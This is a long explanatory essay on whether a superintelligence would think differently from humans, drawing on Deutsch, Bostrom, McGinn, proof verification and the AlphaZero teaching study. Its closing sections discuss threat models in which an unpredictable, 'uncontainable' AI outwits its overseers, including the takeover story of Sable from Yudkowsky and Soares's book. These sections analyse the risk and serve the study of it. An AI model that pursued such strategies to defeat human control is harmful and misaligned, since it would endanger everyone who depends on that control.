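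Patel then said that identical twins who grow up in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, close to the correlation between two tests of the same person on different days. Deutsch suggested that the real cause might be something unknown, such as how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. Twins look alike, so adults might treat them alike without noticing. Patel objected that researchers have never found the trait that all these parents are supposedly responding to.

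Patel is right that this is a weak explanation, but Deutsch didn't need it. He had already said that genes can supply some of a mind's software, and that people can change this software later. If so, the twins could have inherited similar software, and their scores would not count against him. But then it is hard to think of any result that would, because whenever somebody fails to understand something, Deutsch can blame the software and say that the right lessons would fix it. He admits that his claim that people can solve every interesting problem is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could prove wrong.

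Other critics ask at what IQ universality begins. If it began at 90, somebody who scores 89 could never grasp some idea that is open to somebody who scores 91, even with centuries to study it, and there is no evidence of any such line. If there is no line because universality comes in degrees, a superintelligence could have more of it than we do. Deutsch can answer that the line exists but lies far below the normal range, where brain damage prevents a person from learning at all. This answer is consistent, and it fits the fact that IQ scores change smoothly from one person to the next. But it makes universality such a low bar that two people can both be well above it, and one may still need a lifetime to learn what the other learns in a week.

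### Possible in principle

The argument holds only as a claim about what is possible in principle. With unlimited time and paper, people could carry out any computation that a superintelligence could. They might also be able to understand any explanation it found, but that is a conjecture, and the evidence about differences between people does not settle it.

Deutsch's own examples show that being able to think anything implies little about what people will actually learn or achieve. He says that Brett Hall, who has often said he would like to speak Mandarin, never will, because he will never want it enough to do the work. Nothing in Hall's brain prevents him from learning it, so he can learn Mandarin in the same sense that people can think anything. Deutsch also believes that people in prehistory were able to innovate, yet hardly improved their way of life for hundreds of thousands of years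 because their cultures suppressed new ideas.

Deutsch told the podcaster Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, that civilization and our species are able to survive, but that nothing guarantees they will. When Patel asked him about research that might create dangerous pathogens, he said that people should perhaps learn how to make laboratories safer first, and that choosing which knowledge to discover first is an important part of any research. The order of discovery matters just as much against a superintelligence. If it can design a new virus this year and people need ten years to work out a vaccine, the virus will have ten years to spread.

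## Whether speed, number and quality add new abilities

A superintelligence could design a virus ten years before anyone could make a vaccine by having thoughts that people can also have, only sooner. Bernard Jennings argues that every advantage AI researchers claim for superintelligence is better equipment for the same kind of thinking. These advantages include faster processing, more memory, copies that share knowledge and systems that improve themselves. He would replace the word "superintelligence" with "super-equipped intelligence".

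### The "better equipment" argument

Jennings describes intelligence as the capacity to resolve incoherence under constraint, which roughly means making sense of a situation and acting on it when information is incomplete, resources are short or demands conflict. He distinguishes three types of constraint and four mechanisms for dealing with them. For example, a hospital short of beds has a resource constraint, and it could use the mechanism of reallocation by moving beds from one ward to another. From these constraints and mechanisms he derives exactly eight modes of thinking. He thinks a mind that has all eight, tuned as well as possible, has reached the ceiling of intelligence. Extra speed or memory would let it apply the eight modes to more problems but would not give it a ninth.

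Three types and four mechanisms make twelve combinations, so Jennings has to rule out four to get eight modes, and that count is only as reliable as his reasons for excluding them. He also has to say whether dogs have all eight. If they do, two minds can share every mode and still differ as much as a dog and a person. If they don't, minds can gain new modes, and he needs to explain why no mind could gain modes that humans lack.

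He supports the argument with two comparisons. A crane can lift far more than a person, but it is still lifting. A dragster is much faster than a bicycle, but both are wheeled vehicles. A rocket fits his argument less well. If we ignore air resistance and the pull of everything except the Earth, a rocket that leaves the ground at 11.0 kilometres a second and then coasts will get about halfway to the Moon before it falls back. A rocket that does the same thing less than 2% faster, at 11.2 kilometres a second, never comes back.

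Jennings anticipates the objection that a difference in speed can become a difference in kind, as when hot water turns to steam. He answers that steam behaves in new ways but obeys the same physics as water. This is true, but it concedes most of the objection. Adler used the same example for a threshold difference, and worries about superintelligence don't depend on new physics. Jennings also accepts that more computing power changes which outcomes a system can reach. His argument therefore concerns whether the system's internal operations are new, and it leaves open whether the system could do things that people can't do in practice.

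Jennings puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a ninth mode, and adds that he can't imagine what one would be. But a mind that lacked a way of thinking would presumably have trouble imagining it. We could just as well ask him to prove that his list is complete, since "exactly eight" is a claim about every possible mind, and neither side has offered a proof.

### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a mind could be better than ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to that chapter of his book from the reading group mentioned earlier, summarises them:

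- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together. It does best at tasks that it can split into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better.
- A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. It may be no faster than we are at the things we can already do.

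By Bostrom's figures, the speed advantage could be very large, because electronic components can work about ten million times faster than neurons. If a whole mind ran faster by the same factor, it would get through a year of thinking in about three seconds. Faster components don't guarantee a mind that fast, since a brain makes up for slow neurons by using billions of them at once. But even a much smaller factor would make the outside world seem very slow, and Bostrom suggests a fast mind might cope by having a tiny body or living in a virtual world.

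The three forms are good at different tasks, or in Bostrom's term, have different *direct reach*. For example, a person who worked ten times faster would find an obscure fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching separately might find it only a little sooner than one. But the ten people would do just as well as the fast one at counting the trees in a country.

*Indirect reach* also includes whatever a system could do by first creating something else, and Bostrom thinks all three forms have the same indirect reach. A fast mind could spend thousands of years of its own time working out how to build a better mind. A large collective could divide that research among its members, and a quality superintelligence could design faster chips and then copy itself. Each form could build the other two, so all three can eventually do any task that one of them can do directly.

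This assumes that the first system is good enough to do the research. A billion fast chimpanzees would probably never build a better mind. It also implies, oddly, that if people can build any superintelligence, our indirect reach is the same as its own. Genewein and colleagues had to close this loophole in their definition. Equal indirect reach describes only what is possible in principle, so if two sides were in conflict next month, only direct reach would help them.

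### Faster minds and better minds

The collective form may be a weaker version of the speed form. A mind that ran a thousand times faster could do the work of a thousand people in sequence, without dividing the task among colleagues or explaining anything to them. Groups benefit from members who know different things and try different approaches, but according to *Superintelligence 5*, a single fast system could also try different approaches at different times.

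Quality is harder to reduce to speed. The argument for doing so is that a universal computer can run any program, so a fast enough computer can produce anything a better mind could. But the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. He evidently thought it wouldn't. A fast computer could run a human mind, but speeding up a dog's mind would not enable it to do so.

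Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also denies that our advantage over dogs is one of speed, though he admits that we can't say exactly what it is. To separate speed from that advantage, he asks what would happen if we sped up a mind, its surroundings or both. If both ran faster by the same amount, the mind wouldn't notice a difference. If only the surroundings ran faster, the mind would have more information for each decision but less time to think about it. If only the mind ran faster, it would have longer to think about each thing it observed, which should lead to better decisions. But Hutter suspects that limited information limits what anyone can do, however fast they think. A detective with only three clues, for example, might still have two suspects after thinking about them for years.

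Hutter also suggests what amounts to a test of whether a superintelligence would differ from people only in speed. If so, people could record everything it did, play the recording back in slow motion and follow it. He thinks they could do this if human intelligence were already close to the highest possible level, which he doubts but can't rule out. They clearly could in noughts and crosses, where people can already play perfectly and a superintelligence could only play faster.

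Despite the dog example, speed can sometimes turn into quality. In theory, even a simple chess program would play perfectly if it had time to follow every line of play to the end of the game. But extra speed is a very inefficient way to improve. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so each further move the program looks ahead, counting both players' moves, multiplies the work by about 35. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore look just under two moves further ahead.

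A better method helps much more. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique in chess programs, stops examining a move once it finds an opponent's reply good enough to rule that move out. To look ten moves ahead without it, a program would have to examine about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ positions. With it, about 105 million are enough if the program happens to examine the best moves first, so the method has the same effect as a computer 26 million times faster. At twenty moves, the speedup needed to match it would be far larger. More speed can therefore substitute for a better method, but the speed needed soon exceeds what any computer could provide.

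Genewein and colleagues likewise attribute most advances in AI to more efficient search, and say that brute force fails on nearly every problem of realistic size. But they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to a superintelligence. This is consistent with Vinge's point because people, unlike dogs, can use extra time to notice that a method is slow and look for a better one, as they did when they invented alpha-beta pruning. A fast human mind might improve the quality of its own thinking, whereas a fast dog probably couldn't.

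### Copying, merging and pausing

Digital minds would also have some properties that no group of people has, however well organised. Genewein and colleagues point out that anyone with a suitable computer can copy an AI system exactly, including everything it remembers, or save it and resume it later from the same point. A company could run ten thousand copies of its best AI engineer for a single afternoon. It could also restore yesterday's version if today's had learned something harmful.

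Copies can also merge what they learn. A language model's knowledge is in its parameters. When a copy learns from some text, a training program calculates how to adjust each parameter so that the copy would have predicted the text better. If a thousand identical copies each learn from different text, the program can average their adjustments and apply the result to all of them, so that every copy benefits from what the others read. In 2023, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton compared this to ten thousand people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

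Copies of a model can share what they learn by sending each other adjustments to their parameters, which is much faster than putting knowledge into words, as people must. If a model has 49 billion parameters and each adjustment takes two bytes, a full set is 98 gigabytes, which a fast link in a data centre can send in about two seconds. Speech carries roughly 40 bits of information a second, so reading the same data aloud would take more than 600 years. This exaggerates the difference, since people who share a language and an education can convey a lot in one sentence. But much of what an expert knows, such as how to recognise a doubtful X-ray, is hard to put into words.

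Merging works only while the copies are nearly identical. Once they diverge, they may have to exchange text, as people do. Many AI systems also stop adjusting their parameters when training ends, so the copies that millions of people use don't learn from each other in this way. Identical copies are also poor critics of each other's work. If one copy overlooks an error in a proof, the other 999 may overlook it for the same reason. Genewein and colleagues say that human groups owe much of their collective intelligence to diversity, and that nobody yet knows how far a group of similar AI systems can match this.

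Jennings sees merging as ordinary collaboration with better equipment, because people also pool their knowledge, only more slowly. He is right about most uses of merging. Copying a surgeon's mind a thousand times would take minutes, while training a thousand surgeons takes more than a decade, but either way a country ends up with a thousand surgeons. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive who could talk to every employee. In a company of 100,000 people, ten-minute conversations with everyone would take a human executive about eight years of full-time work. Human executives instead rely on managers, whose summaries leave things out. Copies of the AI executive could hold all the conversations in ten minutes, though somebody would still have to combine what they heard.

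The strongest case for a new ability is a problem whose answer depends on several facts known to different people. Suppose a thousand specialists each know one fact, and three of those facts together would solve a problem, but nobody knows which three. If every possible group of three met for an hour, each specialist would attend 498,501 meetings, or about 250 years of full-time work. A single mind that had learned everything the specialists know would have all three facts. It might still overlook the connection, and people with a good search engine might find it without the meetings. But if the single mind found the connection and the people didn't, it would have done something the specialists could not do in practice, even though each of them understood their own part.

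Adding more minds also brings diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the computer industry needs about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep improving chips at the same rate. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* described the same trend in research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, involved putting a piece of graphene on a surface and attaching a few wires. Within years, a publishable experiment could require two clean sheets separated by a layer of another material, and precisely placed wires. With enough computers, a company could start 18 times as many AI researchers within hours or weeks, whereas training that many people takes years. But the AI researchers would face the same harder experiments, and somebody would have to carry them out.

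### How much time faster thinking saves

Suppose a research project takes ten years, of which people spend seven thinking and three waiting for the results of experiments. If an AI system thinks 1,000 times faster, the seven years shrink to about two and a half days, but the three years of waiting stay the same. The project then takes just over three years, which is only about 3.3 times faster, and infinitely fast thinking would save less than three more days.

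But if a rival starts the same project at the same time and works at the old speed, the AI system will finish nearly seven years ahead. The gain and the lead can give very different impressions, as other divisions of the ten years show:

| Waiting that nobody can avoid | Time with thinking 1,000 times faster | Gain | Lead over the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | just over 5 years | 2 times | 5 years |
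| 3 years | just over 3 years | 3.3 times | 7 years |
| 1 year | 1 year and 3 days | 9.9 times | 9 years |
| 5 weeks | about 5½ weeks | 95 times | 9.9 years |

The gain in the last row is more than 45 times the gain in the first, but the lead is only about twice as long. The gain is more useful for judging how soon a disease will have a cure, while the lead matters more in a contest. Even if unavoidable waiting made up half of the original ten years, the faster system would have the result nearly five years before its rival. A rival with equally fast AI would not be behind.

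Number and quality can reduce the waiting, but speed can't. Suppose the three years consist of twelve experiments that take three months each. If the experiments are independent, twelve laboratories can run them all at once, and the waiting falls to three months. If each experiment depends on the previous result, extra laboratories don't help. But a researcher with better judgment might see that only four of the twelve are necessary, which would cut the waiting to a year.

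Economists ask how much more a business would produce with one more worker or one more acre of land. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggests asking the same about intelligence, and calls the answer the *marginal returns to intelligence*. His example, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. Similarly, a laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow gains little from another brilliant biologist.

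Amodei expects the effect of a superintelligence to vary from field to field. He rejects both the view that it could transform the world almost at once and the view that such bottlenecks would leave it with little to add. For biology, the website AI for Less Suffering quotes his estimate that powerful AI could make discoveries at least ten times faster and achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. By the arithmetic above, a tenfold gain is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes no more than a tenth of the original time. Biologists spend much of their time on experiments, so the estimate seems to depend on AI also finding ways to do fewer of them, or more at once.

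Other forecasts have the same implication. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed researchers about an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could, within five years, make technological progress more than ten times faster. The median answer was a 41–60% chance that the argument is broadly correct, much the same as in 2016. In 2025 William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse went further and argued that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Fitting a century of progress into five years would mean going 20 times faster, which is possible only if waiting takes up at most a twentieth of the original schedule. That is more plausible for software, where most experiments are programs, than for a drug whose side effects take five years to appear.

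## Whether some ideas are beyond human understanding

If AI systems did fit a century of progress into five years, results would arrive faster than people could study them. People might never understand some of them, however long they studied. Whether that can happen depends partly on what "understand" means, because a mind can do four different things with an idea: discover it, check that it is right, understand why it is right, and use it.

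Discovering an idea, understanding it, checking it and using it are different abilities, and people often have some without the others. Most students who understand calculus could never have discovered it. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and people took it for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane found out how it relieves pain. Doctors could still check that it worked by comparing patients who took it with patients who didn't. A superintelligence could therefore discover things that no person would have, and people might still be able to check and use them.

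### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known argument that some ideas are beyond human understanding. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. A dog, for example, is closed to the theory of electrons. McGinn thinks there is an ordinary scientific explanation of how brains produce consciousness, but that human minds are closed to it. We understand things by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts combine, and he thinks nobody could use this method to explain how neurons produce conscious experience.

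A question is closed to us only if the limits of our own minds keep us from answering it. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, give whatever lies beyond the edge of the visible universe as an example of something we can't know but that isn't closed to us. We can't observe it, but neither could any other mind in our position. A question that nobody ever answers for lack of money or interest isn't closed to us either.

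The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which people could solve even if they haven't yet, from *mysteries*, which they never could. He often gives the example of rats, which can learn many mazes but never one that requires turning at every prime-numbered junction. He thinks human scientific ability must have limits too, because the structure that makes a mind good at some ideas makes it bad at others. The philosopher Jerry Fodor applied this reasoning to every finite mind. If he is right, a superintelligence would also be unable to understand some ideas, though perhaps not the same ones as us.

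In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel considers people whose mental age stays at nine all their lives. They could never understand the equations of electromagnetism, but the equations would still be true. Nagel thinks other beings could be as far ahead of us as we are of these people. Deutsch told Patel that Martin Rees has a similar view of physics, which Deutsch rejects. In Deutsch's account of that view, people understand quantum mechanics and apes can't, so extraterrestrials might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that we can't. Extra memory or speed wouldn't help us, on this view, because their brains would be adapted to those concepts and ours would not.

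These arguments make closure plausible, but none of them identifies an idea that is certainly closed to us. McGinn gives the most specific example, consciousness. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) reply in *The end of science?* that he can't know as much about it as he claims. To be sure that people will never explain consciousness, he would have to know what it is, how the human mind works and why the two don't match, but by his own theory nobody can know what consciousness is.

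### Tools and other people

Boudry and colleagues also object that arguments for closure usually consider a single unaided brain. No scientist could model the Earth's climate unaided, for example, but thousands of scientists with computers can. Boudry and colleagues imagine aliens visiting the Earth 40,000 years ago and concluding that humans would never understand curved space because they had evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects. Human brains have hardly changed since then, but physicists now have a theory of curved space, and satellite navigation depends on it.

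Somebody might answer that physicists can use the theory without really grasping it. Vlerick and Boudry accept this, and say that McGinn has confused two kinds of failure. We might be unable to *represent* some part of the world, and so never produce a true theory of it. Or we might have the true theory but be unable to *grasp* it, so that it never makes intuitive sense to us. They argue that McGinn has evidence only for a failure to grasp, since he mostly describes bewilderment.

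People can represent things they can't picture. One example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, which hardly anyone can imagine. Sliding a point sideways traces out a line with 2 corners. Sliding the line makes a square with 4, and sliding the square makes a cube with 8, so sliding the cube in a fourth direction would make a tesseract with 16. Each slide also makes a second copy of every edge and adds one more edge for each corner that moves. A cube has 12 edges and 8 corners, so a tesseract has 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges, a count a child could check.

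Intuition can also improve. Boudry and colleagues say that a beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics, while an expert can often tell that an answer is wrong before finding the mistake. They expect that if people do reach the limits of understanding, progress will become gradually harder rather than stop suddenly.

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that a tool can be part of a person's mind. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with a button, including the time to choose the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the head. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant rotated the shape for them, we would call that thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently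 because it is outside the head.

Clark and Chalmers's other example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. They say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she thought about it. One objection is that someone could easily take the notebook away. They reply that it only has to be there reliably when Otto needs it, and that brains also lose abilities temporarily, as when people are asleep or drunk.

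But Otto can read his notebook. If it contained a theory in a notation he could never learn, carrying it everywhere would not help him understand the theory. A person who relied on a superintelligent program to do all the thinking would be in the same position. Clark and Chalmers might say that the person and the program together understood the theory, but the person could judge it no better than the clerk who works through a language model by hand.

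The reply to McGinn is also weakest here. Boudry and colleagues want anyone who calls an idea closed to show that no possible combination of tools, including those not yet invented, would bring us closer to it. Nobody could show that, because one possible tool is a superintelligence that finds the theory and applies it for us. People would then have access to the theory only in the sense that airline passengers can fly. Boudry and colleagues admit that nobody may be able to grasp some future theories, so their argument mainly defends our ability to obtain true theories.

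The history of science is also a biased sample, because it contains only the theories that people managed to think of, and we have no list of the ones they missed. And for anyone with a deadline, very slow progress can be as bad as an absolute limit. The aliens were wrong about curved space, but people took nearly all of those 40,000 years to prove it.

### Proofs that nobody can read

Some people believe a superintelligence would think as humans do, only with better equipment. Some of them add that a result must be explainable to us to count as intelligent. If a machine produced a proof that it couldn't explain to us even with unlimited time, they would call it noise, or at best a failure to communicate. Mathematics is a good test of this claim because mathematicians already accept proofs that nobody can read in full.

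In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest one. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of a list of arrangements of countries, nearly 1,500 in the published version. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that any four-colouring of a suitable smaller map could be turned into a four-colouring of the original. The smaller map must have a four-colouring, because the original was supposed to be the smallest map without one. The original therefore has one too, which contradicts the supposition, so no map needs five colours. The strategy can be explained in a paragraph, but checking the cases took more than 1,000 hours of computer time.

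A 2016 proof by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek is much longer, at 200 terabytes. It concerns Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers for which a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The question was whether every whole number could be coloured red or blue so that no triple was all one colour. Heule and his colleagues found a colouring that works for the numbers up to 7,824, and proved that none works up to 7,825. There are about 3.6 × 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, but they used symmetry and logic to reduce the search to about a trillion cases, which 800 processors checked in two days. A person reading 20 characters a second, without sleeping, would need more than 300,000 years to finish the proof.

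Both proofs are explainable in principle, since every step is simple and a reader with unlimited time could follow them all. Someone could defend the claim on those grounds, but it rules out very little if "explainable" includes a proof that takes 300,000 years to read. That reader would also learn that the colouring fails at 7,825, but probably not why it fails there rather than at some other number.

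Both theorems are true whether or not we call the programs intelligent, though it would be fairer not to, since they only searched quickly. A vet can't explain an antibiotic to a dog, but the dog still gets better. Other vets can follow the explanation, so the dog fails to understand it because of its own limits. Similarly, two superintelligences might explain a result to each other that neither could explain to us, and we would have no good reason to call their explanation meaningless.

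Since 1976, people have accepted some proofs by ordinary computers without fully understanding them. A superintelligence that produced unreadable proofs would be doing more of what those computers already do.

### Finding and checking

People can trust results like these because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Suppose you want to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to make 8,051. If you try dividing by each prime number in turn, you will succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. But if somebody tells you the answer is 83 × 97, you can check it with one multiplication.

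The difference in effort between finding a number's prime factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number into two primes, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core. A person could check the answer in a few days by multiplying the primes with pencil and paper. Similarly, anyone handed the fifty-line proof described earlier would only have to check fifty lines.

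Not every answer is easy to check. One person could confirm that a colouring works up to 7,824 by going through all the triples, which would take about four weeks of full-time work at one a minute. People needed the 200-terabyte proof to confirm that no colouring works up to 7,825. Checking that something exists is generally easier than checking that it doesn't. This matters for security, where an attacker only has to show that one hole exists, while a defender wants to know that there are none. Most mathematicians expect that finding an answer is harder in general than checking one, but this question, known as the P versus NP problem, is still open.

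When a proof is too long for people to check, they can write every step in a formal language and have a program such as Lean check it. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a similar program, so people no longer have to trust the program Appel and Haken used in the original proof.

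If Lean accepts a proof and the kernel has no bugs, the theorem follows from its axioms and definitions. But somebody has to check that the theorem means what they think it means. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. If a programmer used them for a bank balance, Lean would accept a proof that the balance never falls below zero, even if the bank's real customers could overdraw their accounts.

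Lean also checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it, which is useful now that AI systems write proofs too. People could accept a theorem from a system they neither trusted nor understood, as long as they had read the statement and its definitions carefully. But most of what people would want from a superintelligence is not a theorem. Lean could confirm that a drug would work according to a model of the human body, but only a trial could show whether the model is right. A plan for running a country would be even harder to check, because it might be too late to choose another by the time its effects were clear.

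### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People may also be able to understand some superhuman knowledge if someone can pick out the right parts of it. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people didn't, and to teach them to grandmasters.

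AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a weighting of these numbers that gives a high score to positions involving the same idea. Because they didn't know what the ideas were and so couldn't label examples by hand, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for a simple weighting that scored the preferred line higher.

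Suppose, for example, the network described each position with only three numbers, and the preferred line led to 4, 1 and 7 while a rejected line led to 4, 1 and 2. Only the last number differs, so a weighting that counts only that number would tell the two lines apart. If the same weighting works for many pairs of lines, it may represent a real idea.

Many such weightings would be useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept, and kept the concept only if this version then got better at choosing the stronger version's moves in new positions. They also kept only the concepts that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than the patterns in human games.

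The four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Then they studied AlphaZero's solutions. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, and all four did better than they had on the first set.

In the published version of the study, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the test with grandmasters preliminary and present it as a proof of concept. That is reasonable, because only four grandmasters took part. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved. All of them had the same kind of lesson, so some of the improvement might have come from practice at this type of puzzle. The correct answer was whatever AlphaZero would play, so the scores measured how often the grandmasters agreed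 with AlphaZero, not whether they went on to win more games.

Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn, so their study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Some of the rejected concepts may have been too hard to teach, and others may have been meaningless patterns. But the study is some evidence against the idea that whatever people have failed to discover must be beyond their understanding. These players had spent their lives on chess, and they seem to have learned something new from a few good examples. The researchers found the concepts by examining AlphaZero's network, so they didn't need its cooperation.

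Learning a concept didn't make the grandmasters as good as AlphaZero. In a real game, nobody would tell them that a position contains a puzzle, so they would have to notice, with the clock running, that one of the new concepts applies. AlphaZero examines tens of thousands of positions every second and can use everything it has learned on each of them.

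## Patterns and strategies that people cannot predict

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's ideas at leisure, after the games. In a conflict, people would have to work out what a superintelligence might do before it did it, and some writers on AI risk think nobody could. Their argument has three steps:

1. A smarter agent searches options that people have never considered.
2. Anyone who could predict its moves would be as good as it is.
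3. So people can't list its abilities in advance, and what they can imagine doesn't limit what it can do.

Deutsch's claim that people can think anything wouldn't help defenders who hadn't yet thought of the attack.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

When the novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write about an intelligence greater than ours, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected the story: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work that Yudkowsky largely wrote, quotes the letter and uses chess to explain why such an intelligence is hard to predict. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If you could predict its every move, you could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers were far weaker players, so they couldn't predict every move. But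 they knew it would try to win, and they had good reason to expect that it often would.

*Vingean unpredictability* is this inability to predict exactly what a smarter agent will do. Arbital calls the accompanying state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, in which people are less sure of the agent's moves but more sure of the final result. An imaginary program called RandomBlue shows how this is possible even though the moves decide the result. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your percentages, so on any single turn you expect the same from both programs. But if only 3 of the 20 moves are good each turn, RandomBlue has a 15% chance of picking one, and about a 1 in 170 million chance of doing so ten turns in a row. Deep Blue will probably find a good move every time.

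If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, so your chances are worse than you thought, whereas if RandomBlue makes such a move, you can expect to win sooner.

The second step of the argument holds only for people with weaker tools than their opponent. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that programmers of a superhuman chess program give up predicting its moves "without machine aid". They can usually find out its next move by running a copy of the program. But a copy of a superintelligence would be a second superintelligence, which people would also have to control. Extra time also helps. A novelist can write a character who thinks faster than the novelist does by spending a month on a remark that the character makes in a second.

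Being hard to predict doesn't make an agent intelligent. *More on predicting agents* points out that if it did, nothing would be smarter than a random number generator. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy relates the unpredictability of AI to Rice's theorem, which says that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will behave in some particular way. But the theorem covers unintelligent programs too, and people can still prove things about a particular program. The chess argument is more relevant because it depends on skill.

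Even so, the third step doesn't follow from the other two. Deep Blue's moves could only lead to a win, a draw or a loss at chess, however surprising they were. Whether a superintelligence could bring about something nobody has imagined depends on what its surroundings allow.

### Noughts and crosses and air conditioners

Yudkowsky calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* if people can't foresee all the strategies it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives noughts and crosses as an example of a game where no agent can be uncontainable. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and a careful person can draw against even the best possible opponent.

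Most real situations are more open. *What is Vinge's principle?* calls a domain *rich* if, for example, people keep discovering better strategies in it. Geopolitics is also rich because nobody can say for certain which outcomes are impossible. *Real is rich* argues that nearly every real problem is rich, even a chess game between two people in an actual room, where a player could annoy the opponent, bribe the referee or move a piece while nobody is looking. More cautiously, its precise claim is that any superintelligence with more than the most restricted options has at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable.

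An agent doesn't have to be clever to find options like these. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment in which a computer made random changes to a circuit of transistors and kept the ones that helped. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of the circuits generated no signal of its own but worked as a radio, picking up signals from nearby computers. According to Arbital, an AI could likewise be less capable than people overall and still surprise them, if it searched where they find it hard to look.

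*Strong uncontainability* is about strategies that people wouldn't recognise as good even if they saw them in advance. Medieval people who wanted to cool a house might think of diverting a stream through the living room. An air conditioner instead compresses a gas, which heats it, lets the gas lose that heat outdoors, and then lets it expand, which makes it colder than the room. Somebody from the 11th century who saw an exact drawing of an air conditioner would have no reason to expect it to cool anything, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

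Medieval people had brains like ours, so a lack of knowledge was enough to keep them from predicting the air conditioner. We may also be missing some physical law that a superintelligence would discover and use. But medieval people could have felt the cold air if somebody had switched an air conditioner on, and they could have understood how it worked if a patient teacher had explained it.

Some surprises are obvious as soon as they happen, like a checkmate that a player overlooked. Others, like an air conditioner, make sense once someone explains them. A superintelligence might also do things that we could not understand even with an explanation, just as a chimpanzee could not understand an air conditioner. *Strong uncontainability* lists this as an open question. The distinction makes little difference during an attack, but people who survive an attack they understand can prepare for the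 next one.

### The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made Vingean uncertainty part of the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is their prediction of what will happen if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. In the book's online supplement, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses the chess program Stockfish 17 as an example. Yudkowsky and Soares can't predict its moves, but they can easily predict that it would beat them. They think that outside chess, too, the smarter an AI is, the harder its actions are to predict and the easier it is to predict that it will get what it is aiming for.

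Yudkowsky and Soares's book distinguishes easy predictions from hard ones. According to quotations in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, they don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, but think that what would happen to everyone afterwards can be "an easy call". Mowshowitz adds that people can know that an AI would win without knowing how, and that they probably wouldn't know why they had lost. In the book's story, an AI called Sable tries many tactics at each stage, and it doesn't matter which one works.

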